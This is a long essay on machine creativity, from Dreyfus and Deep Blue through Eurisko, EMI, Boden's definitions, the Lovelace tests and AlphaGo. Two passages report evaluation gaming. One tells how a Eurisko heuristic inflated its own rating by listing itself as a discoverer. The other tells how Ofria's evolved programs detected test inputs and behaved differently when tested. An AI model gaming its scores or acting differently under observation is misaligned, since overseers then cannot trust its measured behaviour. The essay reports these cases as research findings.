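Deep Blue's victory refuted one of Dreyfus's arguments about chess. He had claimed that programs would have trouble judging positions. For example, whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, what attacks it and whether checkmate is coming, and some of these depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A program would have to use a crude definition of danger and play badly, or refine the definition until it became circular. Deep Blue avoided both problems by playing out the captures to see what happened, since a fairly crude definition is adequate when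 a program searches enough.

The match also showed that a fast enough computer can win at chess without human intuition. Chess therefore cannot support the argument that human intuition sets a limit on machines, because that argument needs a task that cannot be done without intuition.

Deep Blue won mostly by searching through an enormous number of positions, so its victory did not show that a machine can have intuition. It did use some human judgment, because its engineers took advice from grandmasters when choosing the roughly 8,000 features in its formula for scoring positions. But people had managed to make this knowledge explicit, as with Samuel's list of checkers features, so it had no bearing on knowledge that they could not make explicit. Somebody could accept the result and still believe that no program could see the board as a master does.

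Deep Blue's method also would not work for most of the expertise Dreyfus had in mind. A chess program can list every legal move and tell for certain when it has won, but a nurse who senses that a patient is getting worse has no list of possible actions to search. For such problems, a machine would need its own way of noticing what matters.

### Neural networks and the need for a body

Neural networks offered such a way. A network that learns from examples follows exact rules of arithmetic, but none of these rules refers to straining engines or weak kings, and the programmers need not know how to define either. If a network can recognise a weak king, a computation can do something for which nobody has written explicit rules. Such networks later evaluated Go positions well enough to help beat the game's best players.

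The Dreyfus brothers wrote approvingly about neural networks in the late 1980s and saw them as support for their criticism of rules. Hubert Dreyfus came to regard the attempt to build intelligence out of explicit symbols as a failure, and in 2007 he said of its supporters, "I figure I won and it's over". He had good reason to claim victory over that method. But neural networks run on computers too, so their success weakens any argument that computers are limited because rules failed.

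Dreyfus did not think that networks had solved the problem of relevance. Any set of examples is consistent with many generalisations, and a network may learn one that no person would. The brothers gave the example of an army project to train a network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well on the first photographs, but it had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The story may be a legend, though researchers have since documented many mistakes of this type. The brothers suggested that a network might generalise as people do only if it had a structure like the brain's, human needs and emotions, and a body that could move and be hurt as ours can.

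The idea that intelligence needs a body goes back to the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Dreyfus mentioned it in a footnote in 1965 without defending it, and gave it a much larger part in his later work. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) made fun of Dreyfus's suggestion that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong, which robots have since learned to play.

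Even if intelligence requires a body, this would limit only programs without one. It would not be a limit in principle on AI, because engineers can have a computer control a body. To reach a stronger conclusion, Dreyfus would have to show that some task requires a body that is alive or whose needs are felt.

Dreyfus relied heavily on an example from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know that this must be a playpen, because a box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work this out, and Dreyfus agreed that giving a computer an encyclopedia of facts would not help. Language models, which are neural networks trained mainly on text, now routinely get such sentences right, even though they have no bodies.

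Bar-Hillel's claim about what a program could do was false. A defender of Dreyfus can reply that the models learned about boxes and playpens from people who had handled them, so bodies were still needed somewhere. This is a reasonable point about where the knowledge came from, and it may affect how much credit the models deserve, but it does not change what they can do.

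## 1976 to 2014: Definitions and tests of machine creativity

Creative work usually can't be checked the way one can check who won a chess game or whether a sentence about a playpen was read correctly. People who wanted to know whether a program was creative therefore first had to decide what would count as creative. This became urgent with two programs, one that designed fleets for a war game and one that wrote music, because people disagreed about whose achievements these were.

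### Eurisko and the Traveller tournament

Douglas Lenat earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1976 with a program called AM, the Automated Mathematician. He gave it 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try next. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting operation, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look at extreme cases, which led it to the numbers with only two divisors, the primes. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) recounts that AM also arrived at a version of Goldbach's conjecture. But after about 200 discoveries, the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and AM began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets worked poorly for numbers.

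Lenat's next program, Eurisko, stored heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so it could alter and test them too. He tried it on Traveller, a futuristic naval war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships. Each ship involves about fifty choices, so nobody could check every design. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game, along with a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles between the versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into rules for the next round of alterations.

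After some 1,300 hours of computing, the fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It also included a tiny boat that almost nothing could hit, an idea that came from a simulated battle in which one side's only survivor was a lifeboat. In a typical tournament battle, the enemy started with 20 ships. After one exchange of fire, the enemy had 15 ships left and Eurisko had 81. After four, the enemy had one and Eurisko had 46. Lenat won the 1981 championship without having played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast ships that had no armour.

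In *EURISKO*, Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%. Each morning he read the night's results, deleted the heuristics he thought wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He wrote that the program came up with all the innovative designs, but that "neither party could have won alone". A sceptic in the online discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* thinks even 40% is probably too much, because Lenat was promoting his software and may have used it mainly for tedious calculations.

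Nobody can measure such percentages, but the designs are hard to credit to Lenat. He had started the program with twenty large ships, roughly what most other entrants brought and what the game's designers had found to be best using their own computer model. His main contribution during the runs was to judge which of the program's results were worth keeping.

Many of those products were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit killed only one. Lenat admitted that real navies could learn little from this. He thought the program's lack of common sense had helped it, because human players were copying what works in real warfare.

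### EMI and the Oregon listening test

David Cope started his music program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI), to overcome composer's block. In the early 1980s he had an opera to write, and he hoped that a program that composed in his style would prompt him to write music again. Garcia (2015), in *Algorithmic Music*, describes how Cope entered a composer's works into a database, which EMI analysed to produce new pieces in the same style without replicating the originals. It looked for characteristic patterns of melody, harmony and rhythm and recombined them. When Cope ran EMI on his own music, he thought the results sounded too much like the composer György Ligeti, and he changed his style.

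In October 1997 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter presided over a contest at the University of Oregon. The pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces in the style of Bach. One was by Bach, one was by the program EMI, and one was by her husband, Steve Larson, who taught music theory at the university. The audience decided that EMI's piece was the real Bach and that Larson's was the computer's. Larson said he found it "very disconcerting" that a program could dupe people.

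The result is striking, but it rests on one piece of each kind and one audience. Hofstadter often repeated the exercise in his lectures, and in Outlook India's *Sounds Like Bach* he reports that about two thirds of the audience usually picked the genuine Bach. So EMI could fool a large minority of listeners with a short piece. But in a newspaper report that circulated online as *Silicon Bach* (1998), Hofstadter said that three seconds of EMI sounded like Bach to him, while twenty or thirty seconds made no sense, like random lines from a Keats sonnet.

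EMI troubled Hofstadter because he had predicted in 1979 that a program could compose music as moving as the great masters' only if it had wandered the world and felt joy and loneliness. EMI had felt nothing, yet some of its music moved people. Hofstadter took some comfort from EMI's dependence on earlier composers for its styles, since any feeling in the music might have come from Bach. But he worried that if music is mostly recombined "riffs", it is much less than he had thought.

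Cope noticed that listeners who thought a person had written a piece were obviously moved and speculated about what the composer meant. Once he told them how it was made, they would not admit to having been moved. They revised their opinion of the music, although the new information was about how it was composed and who deserved credit.

People denied poets credit for good poems long before computers. Bozenhard points out in *Criss-Crossing Creativity* that the ancient Greeks treated poets as mouthpieces for the Muses. Plato argued that poets produced their works through divine possession and so did not know what they were talking about. Critics of EMI treated the program roughly as Plato treated Homer, crediting its music to Bach or Cope as he credited Homer's poems to the Muse.

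### Boden's definitions

EMI produced new pieces in old styles. The British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden offered a vocabulary for such cases in *The Creative Mind* (1990). She defined a creative idea as new, surprising and valuable.

The requirement that a creative product be valuable rules out things that are merely new. *Human Creativity and AI* (Xie, 2025) gives the example of an innovative chair that nobody can sit on. Value also depends on purpose. Eurisko's 101-person crews were valuable for winning a tournament but would be worthless in a real navy.

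Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Prime numbers were new to AM, in that Lenat had not put them in, but mathematicians had known about them for more than two thousand years. The first kind of novelty matters more to whether a machine can be creative, since the second depends partly on who happened to have the idea first.

She then distinguished three kinds of creativity:

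- Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as physicists did when they pictured the atom as a tiny solar system.
- Exploratory creativity finds something new within an accepted set of rules, such as a new two-part invention in Bach's style.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that ideas become possible which were impossible before. Chemists had pictured carbon compounds as open chains until August Kekulé proposed in 1865 that the carbon atoms in benzene form a closed ring.

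EMI's Bach imitations and Eurisko's fleets were exploratory, since the fleets followed the rulebook. A critic can therefore accept that machines explore but still argue that they cannot transform anything, because a program consists of rules it cannot change.

Boden did not accept that conclusion. She split Lovelace's objection into four questions: whether computing can help explain human creativity, whether computers could appear creative, whether they could appear to recognise creativity, and whether they could *really* be creative. She answered yes to the first three, but regarded the last as a philosophical question that no list of a program's achievements could settle.

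### Transformation as a search among rules

In papers published in 2001 and 2006, the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins restated Boden's account in formal terms. He described a creative system using a universe of possible items and three sets of rules:

- U is the universe, which contains every possible item of some type, acceptable or not.
- R is the set of rules that determine which items belong to the accepted style.
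- T is the set of rules for getting from the items already found to new ones.
- E is the set of rules for judging how good an item is.

For example, U could contain all 12⁴ = 20,736 melodies of four notes chosen from the twelve notes of the octave. R allows only the 7⁴ = 2,401 melodies that use just the white keys of a piano. T changes one white note to another at random, and E is the average rating from a panel of listeners. A program that repeatedly applies T and keeps the melodies that score well is exploring, but it will never produce a melody with an F sharp.

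But R can be written down, so a program can search for it too. Suppose each possible R names the notes that a melody may use. Twelve notes give 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 such rules, excluding the one that permits no notes. A second search can pick a rule, explore the melodies it allows, and score the rule by the best melodies found. If this search moves from the white keys to a set that includes F sharp, melodies that were impossible become possible, which is what Boden meant by transformation. Wiggins concluded that transformational creativity is exploratory creativity in a universe of rules.

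He also described what might prompt such a change. T may find an item that breaks the rules in R but scores highly under E, which suggests that R is too narrow. Or the search may stop finding anything good, as AM's did, in which case the problem may be in T. When AM declined, Lenat added some heuristics by hand, while Eurisko could make some changes of this kind itself. In one run it changed the "and" joining a heuristic's conditions to "or". The new heuristic was considered much more often but was useful no more often, so Eurisko deleted it and generated a rule against making that change again.

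The claim that a program cannot change its own rules is therefore false of R and T. In the melody example, the procedure for the second search does stay fixed, and adding a third search to revise it would only move the fixed part up a level. Turing made the same point with his comparison to a constitution. If the human brain obeys fixed physical laws, people are in the same position, and nobody concludes from this that Kekulé could not change chemistry.

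A program can overwrite its top-level procedure because it stores that procedure as data. Lenat designed Eurisko to be able to modify its own control code, but reported that this always caused bugs. He attributed them to the program's inadequate knowledge of programming and learning, a limitation of one system in 1983.

E is harder to get right. If the listeners on the panel like only what they already know, the search among rules gains nothing by leaving the white keys. If the program may rewrite E, it can count anything as a success. Eurisko came close to doing this. One of its heuristics rose to almost the highest possible rating, and Lenat found that it had been waiting for promising conjectures to appear and then listing itself as one of the discoverers. To prevent this kind of cheating, he had to stop the program from changing some of its code. Human innovators can also fool themselves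 about the value of their work, but other people eventually judge it. Wiggins showed that a program can transform a set of rules. Whether it finds rules worth having depends on how good the standards in E are, and on whether it can search a universe far larger than 4,095 rules.

### The Lovelace Test

Boden's definitions cover what a creative product is like but not who deserves the credit for it. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) proposed a test to address that question. They thought Turing's conversation test encouraged programmers to fool the judges with shallow tricks, and that the programmers knew it. They wanted a test that a machine could not pass merely because its maker was cunning.

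An artificial agent passes the Lovelace Test if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent produces some output.
2. The output results from processes that the agent can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error.
3. The agent's designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the agent produced the output.

The second condition rules out accidents. In a passage quoted in the blog post *The Lovelace Test Responds* (2015), Bringsjord and his colleagues imagine a factory robot that mistakenly attaches a spare tyre to a car's bumper. Some designers see the result as the first step towards a new type of car. The robot did not originate the car, whether the cause was a hardware fault or a programmer's mistake. A programmer's mistake would be repeatable, so the second condition would not exclude it. The third would, because the programmers could find the mistake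 and explain what happened. The blog's author asks who did originate the car. Perhaps the designers who saw its possibilities did, just as Lenat deserved some credit for recognising good heuristics.

The third condition matters most, and it describes the designer rather than the machine. When Lenat first saw the heuristic with the near-perfect rating, he could not understand what it was doing to earn it. If his puzzlement had been enough, his program would have passed the test with a worthless trick and then failed once he worked the trick out, even though the program had not changed. The word "cannot" is supposed to prevent this by requiring that the designer could never explain the output. But nobody can observe that, because a designer who has failed so far may still succeed later.

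A trained neural network makes the difficulty plain. Suppose one has learned from thousands of paintings and produces a seascape with a green sky. It can produce the picture again from the same starting numbers, so it meets the first two conditions. Its designer wrote the training procedure and chose the paintings but has no idea why the sky is green. Whether the network passes depends on what counts as an explanation:

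- If a record of every multiplication is enough, the designer can explain the picture by running the network again and writing down each step. Every digital computer then fails the test, whatever it produces.
- If an explanation must make the choice of green intelligible, the network may pass. But so may a network that labels a photograph of a bus as an ostrich for reasons its designer cannot find.
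- If it is enough to trace the picture to its sources, the designer could retrain the network without certain paintings and see when the green sky disappears. This might take years, but the test sets no time limit.

In *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, Riedl (2014) reports the objection that the original Lovelace Test is unbeatable. According to this objection, anyone with the resources to build an agent could, given enough time, explain its output. This applies even to learning systems, because one can deduce the data needed to produce the output. On that reading, the test rules out machine creativity by definition, and a machine's failure is not evidence about its abilities. On a looser reading, a machine passes if its designer does not know how it produced the output, which is not in itself evidence of creativity.

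The test can still help decide when a designer should lose credit. The designer of the painting network could not have planned the green sky, so she has a weaker claim to it than Abramson's dead composer has to the symphonies she planned. The credit the designer loses need not go to the machine, because some of it may belong to the painters whose work the network learned from, and some to nobody.

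### Riedl's replacement

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, dropped the designer from the test. In his version, a human evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story or a painting, and a set of constraints in ordinary language. His example is a love story in which aliens abduct the boy and a talking cat helps the girl save the world. The agent passes if it produces a work of the right type and the evaluator is satisfied that it meets every constraint. A referee who knows the art form can veto any request that would be unrealistic for an average person. The work does not have to be beautiful, or better than an unskilled person could manage.

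The test also scores the agent. Each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another in each round until the agent fails. If it fails at four, six and eight constraints with three evaluators, its score is the average, 6. Riedl set no pass mark, so the scores only compare one agent with another. He wrote in 2014 that no existing story generator could pass, mainly because most needed somebody to describe the story's world in advance. Language models now write the story about the talking cat without difficulty.

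Riedl's test is much easier to carry out than the 2001 test, and an evaluator who wants the machine to fail can make up requests that no programmer foresaw. But it measures something different, because the evaluator supplies the aliens and the cat, and the machine earns marks for following instructions. A machine could therefore score very highly without contradicting Lovelace. To pass, it must still fill in much that the request leaves out, which takes at least exploratory creativity. The test gives no marks for transformational creativity, and a machine that answered a request for a portrait by inventing Cubism might fail.

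### People judging AI-generated art

Boden suggested in 2010 that a program would pass a Turing test for art if people could not distinguish its work from a human's or saw as much aesthetic value in it. Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, tested both criteria with 46 Polish master's students who had a background in cognitive or computer science. Most of the AI images were ones OpenAI had posted online from its image generator DALL-E 2, and Gajewska matched each of these with a human work of similar style and content.

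The students did three tasks:

| Task | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the AI image from a pair | 5 pairs | 75.2% correct |
| Say whether a single image is by AI | 3 images | 46.4% correct |
| Rate how much they like an image, from 1 to 5 | 2 by AI, 2 by people | Average 3.3 for AI, 3.2 for people |

Guessing would give 50% on the first two tasks, so the students did clearly better than chance when they could compare two images and no better than chance when they saw only one. Only 21.7% recognised that DALL-E 2 had made a picture of a melancholy puppy drinking coffee in a diner, in the style of Edward Hopper. Gajewska suggests that pairs are easier because people can look for the less ideal of the two. One pair was also easy because it set an AI version of Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss* beside the famous original, and 93.5% answered correctly.

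Gajewska concludes that the AI images matched the human ones in aesthetic value, but four images are too few to support this. The averages also combine two opposite results. The students preferred an AI image to a seventeenth-century painting by 3.9 to 2.7, but in the other comparison they preferred the human work by 3.4 to 3.0. With different pictures, either the AI or the human images could have scored higher overall.

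The study also differs from both versions of the Lovelace Test. Nobody asked whether DALL-E 2's designers could explain the images, and the students set no constraints. OpenAI had chosen which images to post, and Gajewska chose among those, so the students saw only images that people had selected twice. Such selection can affect judgments a good deal. In a 2021 experiment that Gajewska describes, readers could not reliably tell a language model's poems from human ones when people had picked the model's best attempts.

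Gajewska's students at least rated the pictures without being told who had made them. In a 2020 experiment that she cites, Ragot, Martin and Cojean told people whether a painting was by a human or by AI. People rated the paintings they believed were by humans higher for beauty, novelty and meaning, much as Cope's listeners had thought less of EMI's music once they knew a computer program had composed it. Ratings given after people learn who made a work are therefore poor evidence about whether machines can produce good art, because they partly reflect opinions about who deserves credit.

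## 2016 to 2022: Game programs that found moves no one had taught them

In a board game, whether an unusual idea works doesn't depend on what people think of the player who had it. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one at Go. In the second game it played a move that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. DeepMind's engineers had not taught it that move.

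Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives typical figures of 250 legal moves in a position and 150 moves in a game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. That makes about 10^360 lines of play in Go and 10^123 in chess. Nobody had written a good formula for scoring Go positions either, so Deep Blue's combination of fast search and a handmade formula did not work for Go. Strong players could not supply the rules for such a formula. In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis recalls that they often said they had played a move because it "felt right".

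### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo used two neural networks and a search. Given a position, the policy network assigned each legal move a probability, and the value network estimated who would win.

DeepMind first trained the policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server. For each position, training slightly adjusted the network's numerical weights to make the human player's move more probable. On positions it had not seen, the network's first choice matched the human's 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program.

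The network also found its own features, as Samuel had wanted his checkers program to do. It had 13 layers, and each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum over a small patch of the layer below. Early units can therefore respond to arrangements of a few neighbouring stones, and later units to combinations of those arrangements. Training sets the weights, and so determines which patterns the network responds to. DeepMind supplied some ready-made features along with the positions of the stones, but these helped only a little, and the network still predicted 55.7% of the moves without them.

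DeepMind then made a copy of the policy network and improved it by having it play against its own earlier versions, rewarding it only for winning. This stronger copy played 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winner from one position in each game. DeepMind used only one position per game because an earlier version trained on whole human games had memorised how those games ended and predicted the results of new ones poorly.

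The search combined the two networks. It ran many simulations from the current position, and at each step a simulation followed the move with the highest total of

Q + a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through that move, P is the probability from the policy network, and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo scored it with the value network and by quickly playing the game out to the end, then blended the two scores. It then updated Q for every move on the path to that position. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

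The policy network proposes moves, as players do by intuition. It takes about three milliseconds and does not examine the moves' consequences. The version trained by self-play, using no search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. Simon had described intuition as recognition, and that description fits a network that has learned which moves suit which patterns well. The network also does roughly what Dreyfus called "zeroing in", while the search does the "counting out", and both are computations.

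These results show that a program can make good judgments of a kind that experts could not reduce to rules, but not that a move feels right to the network or that a player's brain works the same way.

### Move 37

In the second game, AlphaGo played black, and at move 37 it pressed down on a white stone from the fifth line in from the edge. Players commonly do this from the fourth line, but teachers warned that doing it from the fifth gives the opponent too much secure territory along the side. One commentator said, "I think we're seeing an original move", and checked his screens in case somebody had made an error. Fan Hui, the European champion, whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, said that the move went against all conventional teaching and that no experienced human player would have chosen it.

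Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. The search rule explains how a program can choose a move it rates as so improbable. To use invented numbers, an ordinary move might have a P of 0.4 and the strange one a P of 0.0001. If they look equally good otherwise, the search will try the ordinary move about 4,000 times before its bonus falls to that of the untried move, since 0.4 / 4,000 = 0.0001. Then the strange move gets its first simulation. If simulations through it keep ending in better positions, its Q stays high while both bonuses keep shrinking, and the search will eventually have tried it most.

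The low probability came from a network trained to predict human moves, but AlphaGo's search, which relied partly on a value network trained on the program's own games, rated the move as good. AlphaGo was therefore not just reproducing the most typical human move, although it could predict that move fairly accurately.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 shows only that the move was unusual. Most of the more than 300 empty points on the board would have been absurd places to play, and they had tiny probabilities too. Hassabis himself says that anyone can play an original move at random, and that it is creative only if it is also effective. As evidence that move 37 was effective, Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. But one won game cannot show how much one move contributed, and Hassabis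 was describing his own company's program. Fan Hui had joined DeepMind's research by the time he praised the move. Lee Sedol had less reason to flatter the program. In a statement on Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, he says "Surely, AlphaGo is creative" and explains that he had thought of it as merely a machine that calculated probabilities until this move changed his mind.

Two games later Lee played a move that Google also rated at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo answered it with a mistake and lost. It probably overlooked the move because its search rule made it look late at moves it considered improbable, and human intuition can miss strong moves in much the same way.

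Google called AlphaGo "really a human achievement", which need not contradict Lee. The engineers deserve credit for the program, but none of them could have suggested move 37, and the people whose games trained the policy network would almost never have played it. It is hard to see why either group should get credit for choosing the move. Turing had said in 1951 that he would be inclined to credit a machine in such a case. In Boden's terms the creativity was exploratory, because the move broke a convention of good play but obeyed the rules of Go.

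### Learning without human games

AlphaGo had studied games played by people, so a sceptic could still credit its skill to them. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from games against itself. A single network replaced the earlier two, and its only input was the current and recent positions of the stones. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explain that the new program also did without the quick random games that earlier versions used to help judge a position.

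Before each move, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations guided by its network. The search usually chose better than the network did unaided, so the network could learn from it. Training reduced this quantity:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first part compares v, the network's forecast of the result, with z, the actual result, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the network forecast 0.2 and the player lost, the error is (−1.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers the forecast for similar positions. The second part compares p, the network's probability for each move, with π, the move's share of the search's simulations. If the network gave a move 10% and the search gave it 60%, training raises the network's probability for that move. The full formula has a further term that discourages very large weights. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better training targets for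 the network.

Samuel had to fix the weight his program gave to pieces to keep its self-correction from becoming circular. AlphaGo Zero instead corrected itself using the result of each finished game, which the rules of Go determine.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it defeated that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master, which did use human games, had won 60 straight online games against top professionals. Without any search, the larger network had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the complete system that beat Fan Hui. The later network could apparently recognise at once much of what the first AlphaGo had needed a search to find.

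Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. The program therefore did not need human examples to become strong, and learning only from them would have made it weaker.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, then came to favor some variations that nobody had known. After three hours it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. But it learned very late about ladders, simple chains of captures running across the board. People learn ladders in their first lessons and can follow one by imagining the same step repeated. This order of learning is some evidence that the program did not come to understand Go as people do, even where it reached the same moves.

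Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, lost 3–0 to Master in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

### What players learned from the programs

If the programs had found something new, people should have been able to learn from it. Shin and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of this by using a superhuman program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players had made since 1950. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Shin and colleagues found better moves and much more innovation in the opening in games from 2018 to 2021. *Computers and chess masters* adds that novelty was associated with better decisions after the new programs arrived.

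The timing alone does not prove that the programs caused the improvement, but *Computers and chess masters* describes a useful comparison. Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

The measure of quality needs care because a player who copies a program's moves will score well when a similar program rates them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have agreed with the programs' choices much more often since 2017. A move that is new in human games may therefore be one the player memorised from a program. This makes the study weaker evidence that people became more creative, but it is still good evidence that they could learn from the programs, since professionals whose living depends on winning chose to adopt the programs' moves.

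In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such knowledge directly from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that taught itself chess as well as Go. They compared the network's internal activity along a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with its activity along a worse line that its search had rejected. They looked for a direction in that activity, which is a list of numbers with as many zeros as possible, on which the preferred line scored higher at every step. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept.

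Most candidates were useless or already familiar. To find the useful ones, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions illustrating each candidate and tested whether it then played better in new positions of the same kind. They also discarded candidates that patterns in grandmasters' games explained just as well as patterns in AlphaZero's own games did.

They then tested four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts:

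| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn beside the king, then brought it back to the same square. This seemingly pointless detour matters several moves later, when White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad exchange. White comes out ahead because the pawn has moved, and would otherwise be losing.

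The study had only four participants and no comparison group, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. However, the grandmasters said that some ideas were new to them. They learned from worked examples rather than rules, much as the Dreyfus brothers said human experts do, because the researchers could find the concepts in the network more easily than they could put them into words.

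### Surprises in simulated evolution

Go and chess programs find new ways to do what their designers wanted. Programs that imitate evolution have also found solutions their designers had not intended or had thought impossible. Such a program keeps a population of candidate designs, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats this for many generations. Lehman and colleagues collected researchers' first-hand accounts of these solutions in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).

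In one account, researchers wanted a six-legged robot to have many different ways of walking, so that it could switch to another if a leg broke. They classified each gait by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that the robot could not walk without ever putting a foot down. The program found a gait that did this, in which the robot turned over onto its back and walked on its elbows.

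In another case, Charles Ofria was studying small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. He wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested every mutant separately and deleted any that was faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then rose anyway. Ofria discovered that his test always used the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. When he varied the inputs, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. Some of these passed the test by luck and copied themselves faster afterwards.

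The collection consists of anecdotes that researchers thought worth telling, so it cannot show how often such things happen. But a single case is enough to refute the claim that a program can find only the kinds of solution its makers had in mind, and Ofria had specifically tried to rule out the solution his program found.

### The argument from a space fixed in advance

A critic can accept all these results and still object that AlphaGo only searched a space that people had fixed in advance. It received the rules of Go and the goal of winning, and those rules already determined which positions it could reach. Living things, on this view, face possibilities that nobody could list.

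The best-developed version of the argument relies on affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the actions that an object makes possible for a particular creature. Renaudo, Zech and colleagues (2022) give the example of a coffee mug in *Computational models of affordance for robotics*: a person can drink from it, a rodent can hide behind it and an insect can land on it. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that nobody could list all of an object's uses in advance. They conclude that only organisms, not algorithms, can deal with new uses, and that AI in its present algorithmic form will therefore never reach general intelligence. Jaeger and colleagues extended the argument in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024). They say that an organism sets its own goals, and that what matters to it depends on those goals and on what its surroundings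 allow it to do. They hold that no algorithm can completely capture how an organism picks out what is relevant.

The first objection is that a space fixed in advance may leave all the creative work to be done. An alphabet fixes the set of possible novels. With 30 letters and punctuation marks, there are 30^500,000 texts of half a million characters, a number more than 738,000 digits long. *Middlemarch* was among the possible texts of its length before George Eliot was born, and nobody thinks this made writing it routine. Nearly all the other texts are gibberish, and the hard part is finding one worth reading. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, and a player can know the rules that fix them without knowing which ones are worth aiming for. If searching a fixed space rules out creativity, novelists and human Go players are not creative either.

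Roli and his colleagues could reply that an alphabet determines which strings of letters are possible, but not what they mean or what anyone will do with them. No list of strings would show, for example, that someone might use a copy of *Middlemarch* to prop up a table. This distinction is fair, but it applies equally to programs. A robot may have a fixed set of motor commands, but what a command accomplishes depends on what the robot's arm meets.

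A program can find uses that nobody has listed if it can try things and tell whether they worked, so the step from "nobody can list the uses" to "no algorithm can find them" is weak. Nobody had listed elbows among the things a robot could walk on, but the program tried random changes, measured the results, and kept a gait that used elbows. Turing had proposed that a learning machine should search in this way.

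That robot's search took place in a simulation whose physics people had written, so a critic may say that elbow-walking was already in the search space. *Emergence of Organisms* gives an example from outside a simulation. A floor-sweeping robot hits something and gets a dent that happens to fit the bumps in the floor near its charging sockets, which helps it reach them faster. Nobody planned for the dent, and nothing in the robot's program refers to dents, but if the program learns from how long each route to a socket takes, it can come to favour the routes on which the dent helps.

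The robot would learn less if it could not sense the bumps. Organisms can evolve new senses and most machines cannot, but this is not obviously a limit in principle, since engineers can add sensors and a program could propose which ones to add. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* sets out a design for a robot that would learn from experience what objects are good for. A design alone does not prove the critics wrong, but they claim that no such design could succeed, and the impossibility of listing every use does not establish that.

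Jaeger and colleagues may still be right that a living thing is not a computation. But that would limit AI only if there were a task that only living things could perform, and finding a use that nobody foresaw is not such a task.

### Who set the goal

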